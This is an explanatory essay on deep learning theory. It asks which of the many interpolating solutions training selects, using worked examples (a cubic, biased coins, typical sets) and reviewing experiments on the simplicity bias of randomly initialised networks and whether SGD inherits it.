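# Whether training selects the simplest solution, the most probable one or a typical one

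## What is being asked when many solutions fit the same data?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "frog", through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and with different weights it might label the same photograph "truck". Engineers choose the architecture (how many units the network has and how they connect), and training sets the weights. A large network often has far more weights than training examples, so very many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly but give different outputs for other inputs. Training returns one of these settings, and deep learning theorists dispute whether it is the simplest, the most probable under tendencies built into the network, a typical member of the whole set, or whichever one the training procedure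 happens to reach.

The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. It starts from random weights, runs a small batch of examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the correct labels. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to the weights lowers the loss fastest, moves the weights slightly in that direction and repeats with the next batch.

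A "solution" can mean either a setting of the weights or the function those weights compute. The distinction matters because many settings can compute the same function. For instance, if all the weights leading out of a unit are zero, the weights leading into it can take any values without changing the output. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) calls a solution with no errors on the training data an interpolator.

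### Networks that memorise

For a long time, the usual explanation of why a fitted model predicts well was that the model could fit only a limited range of patterns. If a class of functions is too small to fit arbitrary noise, a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether this explanation could hold for neural networks. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, and replaced every training label with a random one, so one frog might be labelled "ship" and the next "horse". They then trained ordinary image networks on the relabelled data without changing the SGD settings.

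| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing among ten classes scores 10%, so the networks had learned nothing that carried over to new images. They had still memorised the training set almost without error. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels, so the networks were learning from the remaining signal while memorising the corrupted labels.

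*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that SGD did reach functions that memorise random labels. The older explanation therefore can't be saved by supposing that SGD reaches only a small, well-behaved part of what the architecture can express. The usual explicit restraints on training, such as a penalty on large weights, don't account for the difference either, since the table's figures for true labels come from runs without them.

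The experiment shows that a network can memorise nonsense. A theorem in the same paper implies that a network can also fit the true labels perfectly and still fail on new images. It proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n inputs of d numbers each. For all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours as in the experiment, this requires 122,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the small Inception network. So some network of that size labels all 50,000 training images correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly. There are 10 to the power 10,000 ways to label the test images. All of them are compatible with a perfect training score, and nearly all are about as accurate as guessing.

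Fit therefore cannot distinguish the solutions that generalise from those that don't. The selection must come from an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learning process prefer one solution to another when both fit the data. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes it, from a Bayesian point of view, as the assumptions made about the function before any observation. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the memorisation results call for no rethinking, because a model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still strongly prefer some solutions. Researchers disagree about how surprising those results are, but both sides need an inductive bias to explain generalisation. Where that bias comes from and what it favours are open questions.

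### Three points and a cubic

A case small enough to work by hand shows what the candidate answers mean. Suppose the training data are three points: the input 1 has the label 1, 2 has the label 2, and 3 has the label 3. The obvious rule is y = x. Another rule that fits is

y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3),

because the added product is zero at each training point. At x = 4 the first rule gives 4 and the second gives 10. Multiply the product by any constant c and the fit is still perfect, while the prediction at 4 becomes 4 + 6c, which can be any number at all. The model here is a cubic with four coefficients, which play the part of the weights, and three data points cannot pin down four coefficients. (Wilson uses a similar contrast, between a straight line and a polynomial of high order.)

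Most people would choose the straight line because it is simpler. The most general measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. "Return x" is a shorter program than one that also computes the product. No general procedure can compute the shortest length, so experiments use proxies such as the size of a compressed file. The length also depends on the programming language. The second rule could be shorter in a language that has a one-letter command for it. Switching languages changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount, but for objects as small as these, that amount can determine which is shorter.

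Probability offers another way to rank the fits. The prior is the probability of each function when the weights are drawn at random, before any data are seen. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, write it P(f), the chance that randomly drawn weights compute the function f. The posterior is the prior restricted to the functions that fit the training data S and rescaled to sum to one:

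P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits the data, and 0 otherwise.

P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit the data. It is the same for every interpolator, so if one interpolating function was a thousand times more probable than another before the data came in, it still is afterwards. With noiseless data, all the preference among interpolators therefore comes from the prior. In terms of weights, the posterior probability of a set of functions is the fraction of the interpolating volume that produces functions in that set. The volume of a region of weight space here means the probability that the random draw lands in it.

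Suppose we draw each of the cubic's four coefficients independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among the cubics that pass through the three points, c then follows a bell curve with mean −11/194 (about −0.057) and standard deviation about 0.072. The straight line, c = 0, is within one standard deviation of that mean, but the distribution gives it no extra weight.

### Four selection rules

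The *simplest* solution is the function that fits the data and scores lowest on a stated measure of complexity. Which function that is depends on the measure. The straight line has the shortest program, but a slightly bent curve, with c = −0.057, has the smallest sum of squared coefficients, another common measure. Harel and colleagues study a rule that returns the network with the fewest weights among those that fit the data. Even if training followed such a rule, we would still need to explain why simple functions predict well. Older theorems connect the simplicity of a whole class of functions to good prediction, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no such theorem for a single function.

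One option is to choose the *most probable* function, the one with the highest posterior probability, which is also the interpolator with the highest prior. For the cubic, whose possible solutions form a continuum, "most probable" means the peak of the probability density, which is again at c = −0.057. In a network, unlike in the cubic, the most probable weights do not in general compute the most probable function, a point that *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) stresses. A function may be probable because a vast number of weight settings compute it, even if none of those settings is especially probable on its own.

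*Drawing a solution at random* means picking random weights, checking whether they fit the training data, and repeating until a setting does. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) analyses this procedure, known as guess and check, which yields exactly one draw from the posterior. It takes 1/P(S) attempts on average, which is too many for any network of practical size. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, call such a random pick the "dumbest possible" learning rule. It is useful to theorists because if a learner with no optimiser generalises, the optimiser cannot be the reason. The solution drawn will have the properties that nearly all draws share, so it is typical, but it can differ greatly from the most probable one.

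One answer is to take whichever solution the optimiser reaches first. The choice then depends on where SGD starts and how it moves, because it stops near the first interpolator it meets. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) surveys research on this idea. That research starts from the belief that gradient methods by themselves favour solutions that generalise. Zhang and colleagues work out which solution SGD reaches when a model is linear in its weights, as the cubic is. Every step adds some multiple of a training input (for the cubic, the list 1, x, x², x³) to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they remain a combination of training inputs, and only one such combination fits the data, the interpolator with the smallest sum of squared weights. So SGD started from zero gives c = −0.057.

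If SGD on the cubic starts from random coefficients instead, part of that randomness survives training. The three points don't constrain one direction in the space of coefficients, and SGD never moves the coefficients along it, so their starting value in that direction stays the same. If the starting coefficients are drawn from the same bell curves as the prior, the trained coefficients follow exactly the posterior distribution, so SGD samples solutions with the same probabilities as guess and check. There is no such general identity for real networks, and experiments have to determine whether something close to it holds.

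| Selection rule, applied to the cubic | Prediction at x = 2.5 | at x = 4 | at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest by program length | 2.50 | 4.00 | 10 |
| Most probable | 2.52 | 3.66 | −19 |
| Random draw (mean ± standard deviation) | 2.52 ± 0.03 | 3.66 ± 0.43 | −19 ± 36 |
| SGD started from zero | 2.52 | 3.66 | −19 |
| SGD started at random | 2.52 ± 0.03 | 3.66 ± 0.43 | −19 ± 36 |

### Telling the rules apart

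Different observations would favour each rule. If training returned the simplest function that fits the data, two runs that differ only in their random starting weights would end in the same behaviour, except when functions tie for simplest. Training would also find a short rule even if very few settings of the weights compute it. If training returned the most probable function, runs would also agree, but the result would depend on the prior. A change of architecture that made a different function the most probable under the prior would therefore change the result, even if every function's program length stayed the same.

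If training draws a function at random from the posterior, runs should differ, and over many runs each function should turn up about as often as its posterior probability predicts. Guess and check, where it is computationally feasible, should also do as well on test data as SGD. Mingard and colleagues define a second probability for each function, the chance that an optimiser started from random weights ends at that function, and ask how closely it matches the posterior. Because two networks almost never agree on every input, the researchers treat networks as computing the same function if they give the same labels on a fixed set of test inputs. A large mismatch between the two probabilities would suggest that the optimiser itself affects which function is selected. So would a change in behaviour caused by the step size or the order of the examples alone, since neither enters the posterior.

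Much of the evidence will not distinguish between the four rules. If simple functions also occupy most of the volume, and SGD tends to end up where most of the volume is, all four rules select much the same function, and a network that learns a simple function doesn't favor any one rule over the others. Cases where the rules select different functions are more informative.

In the cubic example, the solutions' predictions differ widely far from the data. At x = 2.5, between two training points, the predictions in the table lie within a few hundredths of each other, so a test set drawn from that region would hardly distinguish the solutions. At x = 10, the straight line gives 10, the most probable curve gives −19, and random draws scatter widely around −19. Standard test sets for neural networks also resemble the training data, so a high test score does little to show which solution's predictions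 a network will give on new kinds of input. Predicting those outputs before anyone has tried the inputs requires knowing how training chose among the functions that fit. This is also why the question comes up in arguments about what goals a trained AI system will have.

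## How can the most probable solution differ from almost every solution drawn?

In the cubic example, the most probable curve was a fair guide to the random draws, since about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of it. That agreement depends on the coefficients having only one direction left in which to vary. When there are many directions, as in a large network, the most probable outcome can be one that almost never turns up in a random draw.

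### A biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and is tossed 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more likely than tails on every toss. That sequence is about 11 million (1.5^40) times more probable than any one sequence with 60 heads. But the tosses will almost always give about 60 heads, because about 10^28 sequences have 60 heads and only one has 100.

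| Heads in 100 tosses | Probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Probability of that many heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 × 10^−31 | 1.0 × 10^29 | 1.0% |
| 60 | 5.9 × 10^−30 | 1.4 × 10^28 | 8.1% |
| 70 | 3.4 × 10^−28 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 1.0% |
| 80 | 2.0 × 10^−26 | 5.4 × 10^20 | 0.001% |
| 100 | 6.5 × 10^−23 | 1 | 6.5 × 10^−21% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Above 60 heads, the number of sequences falls faster than the probability of each one rises. About 97% of draws have between 50 and 70 heads.

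Nearly all draws come from what information theorists call the typical set. A sequence of probability P has a surprise of log2(1/P) bits, and the average surprise per toss is the coin's entropy, here 0.971 bits. A sequence is typical if its surprise per toss is within a small margin ε of the entropy. With ε = 0.06, the typical set for 100 tosses contains exactly the sequences with 50 to 70 heads. As the number of tosses grows, the chance of drawing a typical sequence approaches 1, however small ε is. An unbroken run of heads has a surprise of 0.737 bits per toss at any length, so it never gets closer to the entropy.

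The definition of the typical set is loose. Its members are not equally probable, as MacKay (2003) warns in *The Source Coding Theorem*, a chapter of his textbook on information theory. A sequence with 70 heads is over 3,000 times more probable than one with 50. The definition also depends only on a sequence's probability, so 60 heads followed by 40 tails qualifies, even though it doesn't look like a random draw. A typical probability is only one of the many properties that nearly all draws share. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on video simulation, points out that draws of random noise resemble each other in many ways.

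We can also define a set that covers nearly all draws and includes 100 heads, by adding sequences from most to least probable until their probabilities total, say, 99%. Draws almost never fall in the part where this set and the typical set differ. Whether 100 heads is a member therefore depends on which definition we choose, but tosses almost never produce anything like it.

### The same effect in the weights

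Weights are continuous numbers, so any exact setting has probability zero, and we compare settings by their density, the probability per unit of volume. Suppose the prior draws each weight independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where every weight is zero, but random draws land far from that point. A network with all its weights at zero gives the same output for every input, so before any data arrive, the "most probable" weights compute a useless function.

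The probability of drawing a solution at distance r from the centre is again a product, of the density there and the volume of a thin shell at that distance. The density is proportional to e^(−r²/2), which falls as r grows. With d weights, the volume is proportional to r^(d−1), which rises very steeply. *SunBURST* (2026), a paper on computing Bayesian probabilities, finds that the product peaks at r = √(d−1), with a spread of about 0.7 whatever the number of dimensions. Nearly all the probability lies around this peak because, as *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2017) explains, there is too little volume near the centre and too little density far outside.

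In a 2017 case study for Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics, Bob Carpenter checked this by simulation, drawing 10,000 random points for each number of dimensions. The median distance from the centre was 0.7 in one dimension, 3.9 in 16 dimensions and 16.0 in 256. In 256 dimensions, 99% of draws were between about 14 and 18 from the centre, although the density at the centre was about 10^55 times higher than at a typical draw. A random draw of the small Inception network's 1.6 million weights would be about 1,284 standard deviations from the centre, give or take one or two.

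*Bayesian inference* (2024), an introduction for astronomers, offers an analogy from physics. A small region can be very hot yet contain little heat. In the same way, a small region of parameter space can score very highly at every point yet contain little probability.

Training can reach weights that random draws don't. For example, a penalty on large weights pulls them inwards from the shell where random draws concentrate. In *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) found that a strong penalty of this kind significantly improved how well a toy network with true-or-false inputs generalised for some simple functions. The prior on functions did not capture this effect.

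Many weight settings compute the same function, so the peak and the shell could in principle give identical predictions even though they are far apart in weight space. To find out whether the most probable *function* is atypical, we have to count functions rather than weight settings.

### From coin tosses to test errors

MacKay prints fifteen random strings of 100 digits, in which each digit is 1 with probability 10% and otherwise 0. We can read each string as the test record of one network drawn from the posterior, with a 1 for every test image the network misclassifies. The most probable record is all zeros, a perfect score, but its probability is only 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Typical records have 10 errors, give or take 3. Even the most likely of MacKay's fifteen strings is more than four million times less probable than the perfect record.

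In this example, the most probable function labels all 100 images correctly, while almost every function drawn from the same posterior gets about 90% of them right. The most probable function gives the likeliest label for each image, but it is misleading as a description of all 100 labels together. Similarly, heads is the best guess for each toss of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, but 100 tosses will almost never all be heads. The example assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely to be true of real networks. The more their errors coincide, the less sharply the scores cluster around 90%.

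### Counting functions by complexity

The same product of probability and number decides whether random draws are simple. A program of K bits is a string of K zeros and ones, and there are 2^K such strings, so at most 2^K functions have complexity K. Suppose that exactly 2^K do. Suppose also that the prior gives each of them a weight proportional to 2^(−aK), where the number a measures how strongly the prior favours simple functions. All the functions at level K together then have the weight

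2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K).

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) write P(f) for the probability of one function and P(K) for the total probability of all functions at complexity level K. For any positive a, each simple function is more probable than each complex one. But whether a random draw will be simple depends on P(K), and therefore on whether a is above or below 1.

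If a is above 1, the weight of each level falls as complexity grows, so draws are nearly always simple. At a = 1.5, each level has about 71% of the weight of the one before, and half of all draws come from the two simplest levels.

If a is exactly 1, the growth in the number of functions cancels the fall in their probability, and every level has 0.1% of the total probability. The simplest functions are still the most probable, but 98% of the functions drawn are more complex than 20 bits.

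When a is below 1, the number of functions grows faster with complexity than the probability of each one falls, so more complex levels receive more of the draws. At a = 0.5, half of all draws come from the two most complex levels, even though a given function of 1 bit is about 10^150 times more probable than a given function of 1,000 bits. This happens because there are about 10^300 times as many functions of 1,000 bits as of 1 bit.

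If there are infinitely many levels, no probability distribution can keep a at 1 or below forever, because equal or growing shares would add up to infinity. The shares must eventually shrink, but they can shrink slowly. If level K gets the share 1/(K(K+1)), the shares add up to exactly one, and the chance of drawing a function more complex than K bits is 1/(K+1).

Something similar happens in the universal prior of algorithmic information theory, which runs a random program and takes its output. An object of complexity K has probability 2^(−K), up to a constant factor. The falling-off comes from the number of objects at each level of complexity. Each program must mark where it ends, which uses some of its bits, so fewer than 2^K objects have complexity K. Mingard shows that the shortfall is modest, since for large k at least 2^k/k^b objects have complexity up to k, for some constant b.

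This issue doesn't arise in experiments on networks, because they compare functions on a fixed list of inputs. With yes-or-no labels and 128 inputs, there are 2^128 functions and finitely many values of K, so a flat P(K) is possible. Mingard and colleagues measured a nearly flat one in networks with ordinary starting weights.

### A target among a thousand levels

Suppose now that there is training data with yes-or-no labels, that the true rule, the target, has a complexity of 20 bits, and that the prior has 1,000 levels. Suppose also that every wrong function matches each training label by chance, with probability one half. Each label then eliminates about half of the remaining wrong functions and never eliminates the target.

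A learner that returns the simplest function that fits needs few labels to do well. About 2^21 functions have a complexity of 20 bits or less. After 25 labels, the expected number of these that are wrong but still fit is 2^21/2^25, or 1/16, so the learner will usually return the target. This does not depend on the value of a.

A random draw from the posterior does much worse. With a = 1, the target has weight 2^(−20). The wrong functions start with a weight of 1 per level, or 1,000 in all, and 25 labels cut this to 1,000 × 2^(−25). That is about 31 times the target's weight, so the odds are about 31 to 1 that the draw is a wrong function. The target is still usually the most probable function in the posterior. It has about 3% of the probability, and any more complex function has at most half as much. The other 97% is spread over about 2^976 wrong functions, nearly all of which have negligible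 probability individually.

More labels reverse the odds. At 30 labels, the target has about the same weight as all the wrong functions combined, and at 40 the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favor of drawing the target. Drawing at random requires about ten more labels than taking the simplest fit, because there are about 1,000 levels, or roughly 2^10.

With a = 0.5, the draw needs far more labels, about 512 for an even chance of finding a 20-bit rule. The target has weight 2^(−10), but the wrong functions start with a total weight of about 2^502, almost all of it in the most complex levels. Even a = 0.9 raises the number of labels from 30 to about 122. Small errors in an estimate of a therefore change this number a lot when there are many levels.

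| a | Levels with half the prior probability | Random draw after 25 labels | Random draw after 40 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 and 2 | finds the target, better than 6 to 1 | finds it, better than 200,000 to 1 |
| 1 | any 500 levels | misses it, about 31 to 1 | finds it, about 1,000 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 991 to 1,000 | misses it, over 10^29 to 1 | misses it, over 10^24 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 999 and 1,000 | misses it, over 10^146 to 1 | misses it, over 10^142 to 1 |

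The row for a = 1 depends on how many levels there are. If the level shares fall off as 1/(K(K+1)) instead, only 1/21 of the prior lies above 20 bits, even with infinitely many levels, so the draw has a better than even chance after 25 labels.

The least realistic assumption is that wrong functions match the labels by chance. A function that agrees with the target on 99% of inputs has a 78% chance of matching all 25 labels. Such near misses make the exact target harder to find, but they still predict well, so the odds in the table are a poor guide to test error.

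Mingard proves a result about test error that does allow for near misses. He ranks all functions from most to least probable and makes the prior proportional to 1/rank^α. A function of complexity K has a rank of about 2^K, so α corresponds to a. If α is below 1 and only a fixed fraction of the inputs have labels, the test error stays above a positive floor however many inputs there are. This holds even if the prior has the best possible order for the task, with the functions most similar to the target first. For α = 0.5 and labels on half the inputs, his formula gives a floor of 29% error on the remaining inputs, compared with 50% for guessing. At α = 1 the floor drops to zero.

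If the prior is steeper, then for many targets a learner that tolerates some training errors settles for a more probable function that gets too many of the training labels wrong. Mingard concludes that α = 1, a pattern called Zipf's law, is the best value for learning. He considers this necessary for good learning but not sufficient, because a prior can have the right slope and still give the wrong functions the highest probability.

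### Three meanings of "most probable"

Much confusion comes from using "most probable" for weights, for functions and for classes of functions.

The most probable *weights* are those where the probability density peaks, and the location of the peak depends on how we write the weights down. Suppose the logarithm of a single positive weight s follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density over log s peaks at 0, where s = 1, but the density over s peaks at about 0.37. The random draw is the same in both cases, and s has a 26% chance of lying between 1 and 2 on either scale. The peak moves because density is probability per unit of volume, and changing the scale changes the units of volume. The cubic's most probable value, c = −0.057, is also a density peak, so writing the coefficients differently could move it.

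The most probable *function* doesn't have this problem. Its probability is the total for all the weights that compute it, and a change of scale doesn't affect that total. But the probability does depend on how many test inputs we use to tell functions apart. Two networks that agree on 100 images may disagree on the 101st, so adding an input can split one function into several, each with no more probability than the original. With many test inputs, even the most probable function may have very little probability.

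The most probable *class* is the group of functions that together have most of the probability, such as the records with about 10 errors or the two most complex levels at a = 0.5. Most draws come from this class, so it is also the typical one. Which class this is depends on the property we use to group the functions. At a = 1, no narrow band of complexity has most of the probability, so draws don't have a typical complexity the way coin sequences have a typical number of heads. They can still share other properties, including a typical error rate.

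"Simple functions are more probable" can mean that an individual simple function is more probable than an individual complex one, which holds for every positive a, or that a class of simple functions is more probable than a class of complex ones, which holds only when a is above 1 or when complex functions run out. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence that a random draw will be simple.

### When the rules agree

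When a single function has nearly all of the posterior probability, it is the most probable one and nearly every draw returns it. If it is also the simplest, all three rules give the same result, as in the toy case with a = 1 and 40 labels. The rules can also agree for practical purposes when no function dominates, provided nearly all draws make the same predictions on the inputs that matter.

The most probable solution differs from almost every solution drawn when a large number of individually improbable functions also fit the data. More labels usually rule many of these out, but only if the labelled inputs are of the kind on which the functions disagree with the target. Suppose some functions match the target on every ordinary input and depart from it only on unusual ones, and that 2^j of these variants take j extra bits to describe, for every j from 1 to 100. With a = 1, each extra bit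 halves a function's probability, so the variants at each value of j together have as much weight as the target, and a random draw returns the target only once in 101 times. Labels for a million more ordinary inputs would not change that. The target is still both the simplest function that fits and the most probable one, but about 99% of draws depart from it on unusual inputs.

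## Are random networks biased towards simple functions, and does training inherit the bias?

Whether a random draw generalises depends on how steeply the prior falls as functions get more complex. We could pick that slope in the toy cases, but in a real network it follows from the architecture through the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function it computes. Researchers can estimate the prior without any training by drawing weights at random and counting how often each function results.

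### A hundred million random networks

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this for functions small enough to write out in full. Their network takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, passes them through two layers of 40 units and outputs a 0 or a 1. The inputs can be set in 128 ways, so a function is a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible lists. To check that the network could express nearly all of them, the researchers picked 1,000 lists at random and successfully trained the network to reproduce each one.

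They then drew 100 million settings of the weights from a range that engineers commonly use at the start of training, and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally probable, the chance of seeing any function twice would be less than 1 in 10^22. But many functions appeared repeatedly, and their frequencies ranged over many orders of magnitude.

To estimate complexity, the researchers used a Lempel-Ziv measure, which relies on the same idea as common file compressors. It reads the list from left to right and counts the new patterns it meets. A function that copies its first input gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones and scores very low, while a list made by tossing a coin scores close to the maximum. The more complex a function was, the less often it appeared, and the highest frequencies at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially. The results fit under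 a ceiling of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b),

where K is the Lempel-Ziv complexity, a is about 0.38 and b is about 0. Other measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave the same pattern. (The 0.38 describes a line along the top of the data, on the Lempel-Ziv scale, so it isn't comparable with the values of a in the toy cases.)

There is a general reason to expect a ceiling like this. Suppose a function has a probability of 2^(−20). Probabilities sum to one, so at most 2^20 functions can be at least that probable. A program could go through all the possible weights, stored to finite precision, and list the functions from most to least probable. The function can then be described by the program plus its place in the list, a number of at most about 20 bits. The program's length is the same for every function, so a very probable function must be simple,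 though not every simple function is probable.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the rest. They compared it with an unbiased learner, which picks uniformly at random from all the functions that match the 64 training labels and does no better than chance on the other inputs. The trained network did far better on simple targets, but its advantage shrank as the targets approached the maximum complexity. The number of training steps grew almost linearly with the target's complexity, whereas the number of random draws needed to find a fit would grow exponentially. An optimiser can therefore be much faster than random sampling even if it ends up at the same functions.

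### Each function or each draw?

As in the toy cases, we can tell what a typical draw looks like only from the total probability at each level of complexity. A ceiling on the probability of each function is not enough, because even a prior with no bias satisfies it, as Mingard and colleagues acknowledge in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. At a complexity of 128, the fitted ceiling is 2^(−49), but the average probability of all the functions is exactly 2^(−128). If most functions have a complexity of around 128 on this scale, a typical one must lie more than 23 orders of magnitude below the ceiling.

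In the 2018 paper, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for two image networks, one shallow and one with three convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small pattern detector across the whole image). They measured a function's complexity by the share of images whose label would flip after a small change to the image. The deeper network produced simple functions much more often. The shallow one produced complex functions more often than simple ones, but the researchers point out that each simple function could still be more probable than each complex one.

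*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) gives an exact result for the smallest networks, which have a single unit that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. With random weights, every possible number of 1s in the output list is equally likely, so the one function that outputs 0 for every input is as probable as all the functions with 64 ones put together. The paper also proves that in infinitely wide networks of a common type, the bias towards lopsided lists, which are mostly 0s or mostly 1s, grows with each added layer. These theorems cover only one kind of simplicity, because many simple lists are not lopsided.

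### The architecture sets the preferred complexity

The bias depends on the network's components, including its activation function, the rule each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. The popular ReLU function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, while tanh squeezes every sum into the range from −1 to 1. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many architectures with two inputs and one output. They evaluated each network on a grid of points to produce a greyscale picture of its function. They then scored the picture by how rapidly its brightness varies, the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce it and how well it compresses. The three scores agreed closely.

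| Change to the network | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| More units per layer | None |
| Larger weights or more layers, with ReLU | Almost none |
| Larger weights or more layers, with tanh, Gaussian or sine units | Large increase |
| Layer normalisation (rescaling the signals in each layer) | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) | Strong decrease, whatever the activation |
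| Multiplying signals by one another, as attention layers do | Increase, even with ReLU |

ReLU is insensitive to the size of the weights because doubling a unit's input only doubles its output. Doubling the input to a tanh unit makes its gentle slope more like a step, and many layers of steps can cut the input space into small pieces.

Nearly all the random ReLU networks were simple, so the bias holds for random draws here. Mingard and colleagues measured a nearly flat distribution over complexity levels on lists of 128 outputs, and the difference probably comes from the inputs. On a fine grid, neighbouring points almost always get similar outputs, so the picture is smooth. The 128 yes-or-no inputs are the corners of a seven-dimensional cube, and none of them are as close together as neighbouring points on the grid.

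Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, it produced pictures that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train the network, but it was practically useless.

To test whether trained networks keep the preference, the researchers trained networks to add up several whole numbers and decide where the sum falls in a repeating cycle of length 10, 7 or 4. The shorter the cycle, the more often the correct label flips as the sum increases. ReLU networks fit the training data in all three tasks but generalised only on the easiest. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units generalised on all three once the researchers multiplied the input to each unit by a suitable constant. The best constant was larger for harder tasks. Other activations failed whatever the constant, so a suitable level of complexity wasn't enough.

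In another experiment, each training image showed a handwritten digit next to a band of colour, and either one could be used to predict the label. Networks with a strong preference for simple functions relied on the colour. Networks with a larger constant learned the digits better, up to a point, after which accuracy on the digits fell again. The training data stayed the same, so the change in architecture altered which rule the networks learned.

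Trained networks may compute simple functions because training stays close to its starting point, and random starting points compute simple functions. Teney and colleagues tested this by starting gradient descent from weights that computed a complex function, in an architecture that favours simple ones. The trained network did not end up with a complex function, so the architecture affects the result in some way other than by setting the starting point.

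Most of these networks were small, but the researchers also tested GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They gave it random weights and one random token (a word or part of a word), then had it generate 100 more. Over 1,000 such sequences, the output was fairly repetitive on average. Changing the activation function made it more or less repetitive, mostly in the same way as in the small networks.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

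To test whether the bias causes good generalisation, we need to change the bias without changing the task. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) by varying σ, the standard deviation of a tanh network's random starting weights. When σ is small, the network is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers. When σ is large enough, the network enters a chaotic regime, where small differences grow from layer to layer and similar inputs can get unrelated labels.

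The researchers used the same 128 yes-or-no inputs as the 2018 study, with ten layers of 40 units, and drew 100 million random settings of the weights for each σ. At σ = 1, the prior was close to that of a ReLU network, which is spread nearly evenly over complexity levels. At σ = 8, nearly all draws produced complex functions, even though Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were each about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. There are 2^128 functions in all, so even a function with that advantage would turn up only about once in 30 trillion draws.

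They then trained both networks on 64 of the inputs until they made no training errors, starting from 1,000 different random settings. When the target was simple, the chaotic network made many more errors than the ordered one on the remaining 64 inputs. The ordered network's most frequent function was usually simpler than the target, while the chaotic network usually found functions that were more complex. Both networks did badly on very complex targets. A bias towards simplicity helps only when the target is simple, and all learners do equally well when averaged over all possible targets.

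In a further test, the researchers discarded every function above a chosen level of complexity. Raising this limit beyond the target function's complexity hardly changed the ordered network's errors, because the network rarely produced functions more complex than the target. The unbiased learner's errors grew steadily as the limit rose, because each increase allowed many more wrong functions that fit the training data.

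Mingard and colleagues conclude that a bias towards simple functions isn't enough for good generalisation. As complexity increases, the probability of each function has to fall about as fast as the number of functions grows, so that the two cancel (the case a = 1). If the probability falls even slightly more slowly, they argue, training will usually find a complex function. Their experiments support the general point well, since the σ = 8 network favours simple functions and still generalises poorly. The evidence that a should be exactly 1 is weaker. They could reduce the bias but found no way to increase it much, so they couldn't test whether a steeper prior would do better or worse.

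They also tried to predict the complexity of the functions that training finds from the prior and the data alone. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs matches m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits about one training set in 850. For each complexity level K, the researchers averaged this probability over the five functions with the fewest errors and multiplied it by the level's prior probability, P(K). Five functions represent a whole level only crudely, but the prediction matched the main features of the trained networks' results for both values of σ and several training set sizes. Using one function or 50 instead of five made little difference.

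On photographs and handwritten digits, larger σ and more layers also led to more test errors, and random networks with larger σ produced more complex functions. When the researchers replaced a quarter or half of the digits' training labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the gap between the networks narrowed. They couldn't compute the prediction for image data because there are too many functions.

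One problem with this design is that σ sets both the prior and the optimiser's starting point. Worse results at large σ could come from either, so the prior can explain them only if training returns functions in proportion to their posterior probability.

### Does SGD return each function as often as random sampling would?

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) gave an early argument that training might inherit the bias. SGD with a constant step size moves towards a good setting of the weights and then keeps bouncing around it, because each batch pushes in a slightly different direction. With the right step size, the weights it visits approximate a posterior distribution. But this result concerns one long run around one solution, while the question here is how often separate runs, each stopped soon after it fits the data, end at each function.

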